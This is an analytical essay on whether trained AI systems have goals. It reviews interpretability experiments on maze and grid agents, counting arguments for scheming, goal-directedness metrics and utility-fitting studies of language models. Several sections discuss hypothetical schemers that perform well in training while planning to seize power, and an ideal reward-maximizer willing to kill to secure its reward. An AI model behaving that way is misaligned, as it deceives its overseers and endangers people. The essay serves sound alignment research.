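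About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each of which is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 with high numbers where the cheese was. They replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with the ones the network produced in a different maze. If the cheese was in another place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. In another test, they set just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

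This is much better evidence for a represented goal than anything from CoinRun, because a target encoded inside the network causes its choices. It's less clear that the channels encode what the network is trying to do. A thermostat has a temperature reading and a stored target, and changing either one changes the heating. The cheese channels look more like the reading. They carry the cheese's position to the rest of the network, and editing them may work by making the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference that the cheese makes to the network's internal state, which was often equivalent to hiding the cheese. To find the counterpart of the stored target, researchers would have to find whatever makes the network approach cheese at all, and change it so that the network approached something else.

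A second limit is that the experiment doesn't yet give an example of a *wrong* goal represented inside a network. The target the researchers found is the one the developers wanted. The misgeneralized goal was the corner, and for that they found only a broad change to the network's state that made the agent go there more often. Subtracting the same change didn't make it go there less. Nobody has shown that this network represents the corner as a target.

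### Carlsmith's counting argument for scheming

A common argument is that many goals fit the training data and most of them are bad, so a trained system will probably have a bad one. If "goal" means an attributed goal, the first premise is easy to support, since "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour during training. But these are three descriptions of one agent, and inventing more doesn't make any particular behaviour more likely. If "goal" means a represented goal, each goal on the list belongs to a different possible network, and the argument needs a further premise about which of these networks training is likely to produce.

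Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave the most careful version of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will score well only if it values gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time, because any of these would give it a reason to collect coins now so that it can gain power later. In this sense, more of the goals that lead to good scores belong to schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

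Training data leave the goal open in both the CoinRun case and the argument that counts possible goals, but for different reasons, so the CoinRun agent isn't a small example of what the argument describes. "Move right" fitted the agent's training only because the coin was on the right. An agent that wanted paperclips would have collected coins only if it had understood that it was in training and that doing well would help it get paperclips later.

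Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce any model that scores well, and he sees no good reason to assume that. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but that doesn't make cars hard to build. Knowing that Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one helps us guess where he ate, but it matters less if he may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith also gives a numerical example, using a ratio he admits he made up. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals, about $10^{30}$, for every goal of another kind. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals that remain possible, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

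Carlsmith is persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without some strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that lead to a behaviour still matters in this version. A model could also try to score well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't take that seriously without further reasons, since so few goals lead to it. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal. His overall estimate of about 25 percent for scheming also draws on other considerations, and it applies only if training has produced a coherently goal-directed model that understands its own situation. He is open about assuming this fairly strong kind of goal-directedness. Someone who applies his estimate to any system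 whose behaviour an observer can describe with a goal has dropped that assumption.

### The objection about a goal slot

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible answers. Of all the functions that get the 992 problems right, only 1 in 19,999 gives the right answer to any particular new problem. Going by that count, the network should fail on nearly everything outside its training set, but such networks do generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fit their training data and fail on new data by deliberately rewarding that failure. These networks were often close to the ones that ordinary training produces, but ordinary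 training doesn't end up at them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

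Belrose and Pope's second objection, about an inner slot, is aimed at people who still want to apply the principle to goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested restricting the principle to variables that explain the others. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour and not the reverse, we could count goals without having to count behaviours, and the example about addition would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope think this assumes the AI has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves goals, so that changing what is in the slot smoothly redirects everything else. The phrase comes from Carlsmith, who was describing the language used in some other analyses. Belrose and Pope use the name "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental in this way. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that an AI learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and that talk of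 goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour.

They doubt that training would produce a slot, for two main reasons. First, a general-purpose goal-achiever has to keep information that might help with some other goal, and this takes up capacity that a specialized network could use for its actual task. Second, even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation and a classifier, trained on past cases, picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough suggestions, the system would find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators. This is a fair challenge to the 2019 argument's prediction that a system representing an objective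 will pursue it competently, although it depends on the classifier being as shallow as present-day ones tend to be.

The maze network fits neither view neatly. The edits worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, whereas editing a clean slot for a target location should send the network anywhere. Changing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than changing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track it too. But changing a number inside the network did change where it went, and a view that treats goals only as summaries of behaviour leaves this out. Belrose later wrote that they had not meant to deny that some AIs are well described as having goals.

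Reductionism also doesn't eliminate misgeneralization. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, when the two are usually the same in its surroundings. They answer that there need not be a precise fact about this, and that training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. The CoinRun agent behaved well in every kind of level it had met, but its developers would still have wanted to know beforehand whether it would follow the coin, and they could have asked that without using the word "goal".

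### Counting behaviours or parameters instead

Some defenders of the counting argument replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. If simple functions take up more of parameter space, as a commenter on Vendrov's essay had argued, then counting parameter settings predicts that networks will generalize, and the example about addition no longer discredits counting itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, added in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are two aspects of the same idea. A program that sets its goal to whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and it can end up with any of a huge number of goals.

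Byrnes's example answers the objection about generalization, but it reintroduces the goal slot, because the program has a blank where the goal goes. It also relies on measuring simplicity by program length, and Belrose denies that such arguments are at all relevant to deep learning. Byrnes concedes that if training also favours fast computation, schemers are at a disadvantage because of their extra reasoning, though he thinks the effect might be tiny.

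Another commenter asked what the counting contributes once we weight possibilities by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. He also pointed out that when 2 percent of CoinRun levels had a moved coin, the agent learned to get the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those levels. Byrnes answered that an agent like that can't scheme, so CoinRun is little evidence about systems that can. He accepted that counting gives negligible evidence if scheming is impossible for other reasons. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that CoinRun can't support the counting argument either.

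One of the maze experiments shows more directly that training doesn't favor all fitting goals equally. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. "Find yellow things" and "find lines" fitted the training equally well, but the agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time, which couldn't be predicted by counting the two possible goals.

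The argument could drop the slot and count behaviours instead, meaning complete rules for what to do in every situation. But giving each behaviour equal weight again predicts failure on new addition problems, so the premise about training is false. The count also supports the wrong conclusion, because most rules that match the training data do something meaningless everywhere else, and a system that acts meaninglessly doesn't carry out a plan to gain power. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, it would have lost its capabilities along with its goal.

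Counting parameter settings works better. Let $G$ be all the settings that perform well in training, $S$ the ones among them that scheme, and $p(\theta)$ the probability that training ends at the setting $\theta$. Then the chance that a model which performs well is a schemer is

$$P(\text{schemer}\mid\text{performs well})=\frac{\sum_{\theta\in S}p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta\in G}p(\theta)}$$

This requires no assumption about how a network stores goals. We could even define $S$ by behaviour, as the models that do well whenever they are under test and seize power whenever they would succeed. But the chance of getting a schemer depends on $p$ as well as the size of $S$. If schemers outnumber the rest by $2^{100}$ to 1 and training is $2^{100}$ times less likely to reach each one, that chance is exactly one half. We also can no longer infer the chance from the variety of possible goals, because we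 don't know how many parameter settings correspond to a love of paperclips, or how probable those settings are.

People on both sides of the 2026 discussion came close to agreeing on this. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that only a vanishingly small fraction of the settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent would also make it friendly. The post's author compared this with counting DNA sequences. Very few of the sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection has produced legs repeatedly. The commenter thought the count should set a pessimistic starting point, but granted that almost all the work is finding out how training changes it. The author allowed that such counts are some evidence, but thought they should count for less the further they are from how developers actually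 train these systems. Belrose and Pope go much further and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. To support that figure, they need evidence that training steers away from schemers, as well as a rebuttal of the counting argument. Their essay only briefly sketches such evidence, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do.

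## Goals attributed to language model agents and goals decoded from inside them

Counting arguments concern which goals training is likely to produce. Researchers can also ask which goals an existing language model has. Some infer them from its behavior, and others look for them in its internal states.

People usually justify inferring goals from behaviour by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. A person playing a chess program can't trace its code, but can predict that it will rescue a threatened queen by assuming that it wants to win. In Dennett's view, we may ascribe a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict it. The stance therefore supports attributing goals to a system but leaves open what the system represents.

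### How much a goal helps to predict a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's criterion into a formula. In their main example, a mouse stands at a junction with cheese on its left or its right, sees which side the cheese is on, and moves one way or the other. To test whether it wants the cheese, we choose a utility function $U$ that is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. We then work out how a mouse with that goal would behave. It might be a clumsy mouse, so the method considers every level of competence:

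$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\big)}$$

This is the probability of move $d$ when the cheese is in position $s$. If $\beta$ is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the cheese more reliably. For any given rate of success, this is the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision with $k$ options, the measure is

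$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1k\Big]$$

In maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts what the mouse does, and the second measures how well a random guess would predict it. For longer tasks, MEG sums the difference over all the decisions.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. With the best value of $\beta$, the formula predicts this rate, and its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$. For a random guess, the average is $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function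 predicts its moves perfectly when $\beta$ is negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides, so it depends on the task as well as the agent. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region that a set of policies was optimal for reaching. The policies stayed optimal, but their scores for that reward fell because reaching the region by accident had become easier. When they allowed any utility function over positions, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so the goal that best predicted its behaviour was reaching those squares, which was narrower than the goal it had been optimized for.

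A related theorem limits what the measure can reveal about an agent's ultimate aims. If an agent's choices are connected to a distant result only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the distant one. For example, an AI that earned money only to make paperclips would score at least as high for money as for paperclips, provided that its choices affected paperclips only through the money. Carlsmith's schemer collects gold coins for the sake of something else, but a behavioural measure applied during training would indicate that it wants coins.

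Measuring goal-directedness also requires choosing which variables the goal could be about. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues say that computing a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore not be very insightful. Even with well-chosen variables, a high score doesn't show that anything inside the system represents the goal, since a mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese by simple reflex would score the full 0.69.

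### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that misses the cheese a fifth of the time may not care much about it, or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

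$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its capabilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

If the mouse's nose is right 80 percent of the time and the mouse always follows it, the mouse gets the cheese as often as it can, so its score is $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.5)=1$. If the nose is always right but the mouse follows it only 80 percent of the time, the score is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$. The two mice go to the cheese equally often, so MEG gives 0.19 for both.

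To apply this to language models, Everitt and colleagues needed tasks they could split into parts. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring action that gave noisy results. They first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, with no limit on measurements. From its errors, they simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.4 cm, and the model's real towers 16.2 cm, its score would be 0.5.

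In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, all of them took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

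These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the definition matters more than the scores. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the definition covers only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that developers had trained to finish quickly might score badly on the towers because it was pursuing speed. A model with a perfect score does its best at what it is told, but this could be true of either an obedient tool or a schemer that is complying. "Goal-directed" in this sense therefore can't support a claim that a model has goals of its own.

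### Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went looking for such goals by asking models to choose between possible states of the world. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers offered 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and made them answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapping the order of the options, and fitted a utility to every outcome. The model they fitted treats each utility as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that the language model picks outcome $a$ over outcome $b$ is then

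$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are one half, the language model should choose $a$ about 84 percent of the time.

No utility function can fit circular choices, such as $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer in larger models and made up less than 1 percent of the sampled triples in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that had been left out of the fitting, and predicted them more accurately for larger models. By comparing utilities for different numbers of lives, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

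A good fit justifies predicting further choices of the same kind, but, as with any consistent chooser, it doesn't show that the numbers exist inside the system. Calling the result a value system suggests that the ranking will also guide the model in quite different situations, and that something inside the model represents the ranking and causes the choices. These are separate bridging premises, and Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence for each.

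To test the premise about different situations, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them in software engineering logs. To test the premise about internals, they trained simple decoders that could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal state. But a decoder can find information that the model doesn't use, as Ma and Rui showed with rhymes. A model that had learned which outcomes people generally welcome would probably contain much of this information whether or not it had goals.

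Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of order effects shows how easily people can read a mental state into a fitted model. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was $10,000 it reliably chose the money, and when it was $1,000 it reliably chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is a strategy for expressing indifference, noting that the utilities fit better when they average over both orders. The better fit supports averaging, but it doesn't establish that the model is using a strategy, because averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a slight, meaningless bias towards "A" that decided close cases.

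It is also unclear whose utilities these are. In another part of the study, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities in the same way. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A single set of parameters can therefore produce many coherent utility functions, and each belongs to the model together with its prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes even the preferences of the default assistant, which might seem the ones to worry about because that is the character people actually use. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that the apparent consistency of models' values depends strongly on how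 researchers elicit them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the premise about different situations most directly. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. They then gave the same models writing tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. One prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other offered one it had ranked low. A panel of language models judged which piece was better without seeing what was at stake. For comparison, the researchers also varied the prompts in other ways.

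| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for the models' own preferences is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility had no effect, and the models wrote no better when they were told they could save 1,000 lives than in a contest with nothing at stake. They were able to write better, since they did so when urged to in the prompt.

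This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility as something the model will work for. The forced choices were just as hypothetical as the sponsor, and harmful outcomes within the same story did affect the writing, so disbelief in the sponsor doesn't seem to explain the result. The effect of harmful outcomes also means that models aren't indifferent to consequences in general, though Zhou and Ackerman picked harms that training had probably taught the models to avoid. A preference could also matter without changing effort, for instance by biasing a model's advice in harmful ways. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

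### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to any attempt to measure goals, whether from behaviour or from internals. Several of their examples change the mouse story. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, we can't tell whether the mouse wanted to go there.

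Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. This misdescribes MEG, which gives a score of 0 in such cases, as they concede in a footnote. They reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and an agent's behaviour in a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether it pursues cheese. Testing for that goal requires a grid with cheese in it. Rajcic and Søgaard think the method of Everitt and colleagues might handle these cases better because it takes account of ability. But an agent using all its abilities would do no better in these cases than one acting at random, so that formula divides by zero.

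Their question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. We can always add another condition to the description. If two descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation, we can create that situation and look, as with the CoinRun agent. For example, we could offer the mouse cream cheese. If the descriptions never differ in any situation that could arise, they are equally useful for prediction, which was Dennett's reason for ascribing goals. But nobody can run every test, and a developer may not think of the one that matters.

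Goals become harder to infer in a different way when a second mouse competes for the cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from it, the other may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To work out what each mouse wants, we have to model what each thinks the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem applies to language model agents, which often work with people and with each other. Inferring goals can therefore take a great deal of computation, but a calculation too large to carry out can still have a correct answer.

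Measures that look inside a system avoid some of these difficulties but have others. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes counting a policy as goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss this work as an internal approach because it trains classifiers on models' internal states. They object that different systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so a classifier trained on some systems may fail on others. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may contain no representation of cheese.

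To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because its "goals" are tasks that people trained the networks to do. Hubinger and colleagues would call these purposes, and a network that sorts data points into two groups needn't have a goal at all. The classifier also had to work from raw parameters, whereas the researchers who redirected the maze network edited its internal activity while it ran.

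Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right about attributed goals if "objective" means independent of any choice by the observer, since MEG depends on which variables and utility functions the observer chooses. But a car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and people who agree on that get the same answer. Two researchers who agree on the grid, the decisions and the utility function will likewise calculate the same MEG for the mouse.

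The conclusion doesn't apply to represented goals. Whether editing a particular part of a network redirects its behaviour is a fact about that network, even if another network does the same job differently. Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they warn that researchers who adopt Dennett's view for its convenience can go on to talk as though they had found a goal represented inside the system, when they have only attributed one to it. They also cite a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, whose recordings suggest that the animals represent their progress through a task and needn't represent the goal itself. If language models work like that, a search for a stored goal could fail even in a model that reliably completes tasks.

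### GPT-OSS-20B looks for the exit

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of square grids. "A" marked the agent, "G" marked the goal square and "#" marked walls. They instructed the model to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time.

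The whole map was visible, so the researchers could calculate the best moves and compare the model's moves with them. The model's moves were optimal 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest grids, which were 7 squares wide, and 78.7 percent of the time in the largest, which were 15 squares wide. It made no mistakes in grids without inner walls, but a third of its moves in mazes were wrong. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which rules out a habit of heading in one direction, like the CoinRun agent's. "Reach G" is therefore a good attributed goal for this model, at least on easier grids.

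The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Fewer than 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 percent of those went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key.

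Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model would have a goal that nobody gave it. But the prompt for these grids explained at length how keys and doors work, and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. The model may have carelessly followed this advice where it didn't apply. Running the same grids with no mention of doors, or with some other useless object, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

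The researchers trained a small neural network to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal state just before it began to reason. The network was right for about 70 percent of squares. On average, it placed both the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, though its map of the walls was imprecise. A simpler linear decoder was right for 39.1 percent of squares in the 11-square grids. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to decode but the next move was easier. A second decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards. From the state before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing, so the model's state contained some information about its later route.

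Arghal and colleagues treat the decoded map as the model's beliefs and ask whether its mistakes made sense given those beliefs. This is the right question, because a mistaken agent can still be pursuing its goal. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal, so a wrong move will quite often be right on a slightly different map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one overall. Most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, which suggests that many of the map's errors came from the decoder rather than the model.

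### Knowing where the goal square is

The researchers decoded the location of a square that the prompt calls the goal, which isn't necessarily the model's own goal. The model encodes roughly where that square is, along with its own position and, less accurately, the walls. It would need to encode the same information if it had read the map in order to avoid the square or describe it to somebody. As with the cheese channels in the maze network, the decoder may have found something like a thermostat's temperature reading rather than its target setting.

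Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by copying its internal activity from one grid into its run on another, where the agent or the goal square was in a different position. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed it every time when done at the text of the map or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed from the map is close to giving it a different map. The successful edits therefore confirm that the model's moves depend on the map, but they don't isolate a goal.

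Researchers could test the target itself by keeping the grid fixed and changing the instruction, for instance from "reach G" to "stay as far from G as possible". They could then find the internal activity that differs between the two runs and copy only that activity from the second run into the first. If the model began to avoid G while its map stayed the same, they would have found a represented goal, though one that the user had just supplied. Evidence that the model has a goal of its own would have to come from behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for, such as the detours to the useless key, but Arghal and colleagues ran their decoders only on grids without keys.

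## The 2022 claim that reward is not the optimization target

People have long predicted that systems trained by reinforcement learning will want reward, even if nobody tells them to pursue it. The prediction comes from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Alex Turner opened *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) with that definition and argued that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

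The definition leaves open what does the maximizing. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the objective as "to maximize cumulative rewards along a trajectory". The accompanying mathematics is more precise, defining the goal as *finding a policy* whose expected total reward is as high as possible. That is the goal of whoever is looking for the policy. Control engineers state the same problem as minimizing a cost, and nobody takes this to mean that an autopilot itself wants to minimize costs. Turner suspects that reinforcement learning researchers adapted their wording about maximizing reward from control theory, and that Nick Bostrom then repeated it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as though it described the trained system.

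Written out, the mistaken inference is:

1. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward.
2. Whatever maximizes reward is trying to get reward.
3. So a system trained by reinforcement learning is trying to get reward.

If "maximizes" describes what training does to a policy, premise 1 is roughly true, but nothing about the resulting policy follows from premise 2. If it describes what the policy aims at when it chooses, premise 2 is fine, but premise 1 needs evidence. In the comments on Turner's essay, Richard Ngo suggested asking separately what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the policy optimizes, rather than asking about "the RL agent", which could mean either.

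### One update with two actions

Suppose that a policy chooses between actions A and B and consists of just two adjustable numbers, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The probability of A is

$$\pi(A)=\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}$$

Both numbers start at 0, so the odds are even. The policy happens to choose A, and the reward is 1. At even odds, the slope of $\log\pi(A)$ is $\tfrac12$ with respect to $\theta_A$ and $-\tfrac12$ with respect to $\theta_B$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update adds $0.5\times1\times0.5=0.25$ to $\theta_A$ and subtracts the same amount from $\theta_B$. The new probability is

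$$\pi(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}\approx0.62$$

A reward of 2 would have raised the probability of choosing A to 0.73, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.38. The reward enters the calculation once, as a multiplier, after the policy has chosen. Neither of the policy's two numbers stores or predicts a reward. If training stopped here and choosing A no longer earned a reward, the policy would still choose A 62 percent of the time.

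Training does maximize reward in one sense. Suppose B gives no reward. Half the time the policy picks A and $\theta_A$ rises by 0.25, and half the time it picks B and nothing changes, so the average rise is 0.125. That equals the learning rate, 0.5, times the slope of expected reward, 0.25. So the average update moves the policy towards higher expected reward.

Most modern methods replace the raw reward with an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) gives a common form of this estimate:

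$$\text{advantage}\approx r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is a critic's prediction of the reward still to come, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the critic predicted a reward of 1 and the game ends with a reward of 1, the advantage is 0 and the reward changes nothing. One objection to Turner's argument is that the advantage is an estimate of how an action affects the total of future rewards, not a reward itself, so these methods are better attempts to maximize that total. This fairly corrects the slogan that reward is a multiplier. But the critic is still part of the training process, and developers can discard it once they have the policy.

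### Agents that choose by predicted reward

A planner, by contrast, does have reward as its objective. It uses a model to predict the reward from A and from B, then picks the option with the higher prediction. If it learns that B now gives more reward, it switches to B at its next choice, whereas the policy above would need more training.

The extreme case is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and drops those that conflict with what it has observed. It then takes the first action of the best plan:

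$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,\max_\pi\,\sum_\nu w_\nu\,V_\nu^{\pi}(h_t,a)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the total reward to expect there from taking action $a$ and then following plan $\pi$. No computer can carry out this calculation. Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, and that it would kill people to secure its reward signal. He denies that networks trained in practice become more like AIXI as they improve.

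Some researchers include the planner in their description of reinforcement learning. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which Hutter co-wrote with Michael Cohen and others, describes a step of reinforcement learning as designing an algorithm that "learns to pick actions that maximize its expected reward". In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne published an argument about advanced agents of this kind. Cohen also explained it in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea.

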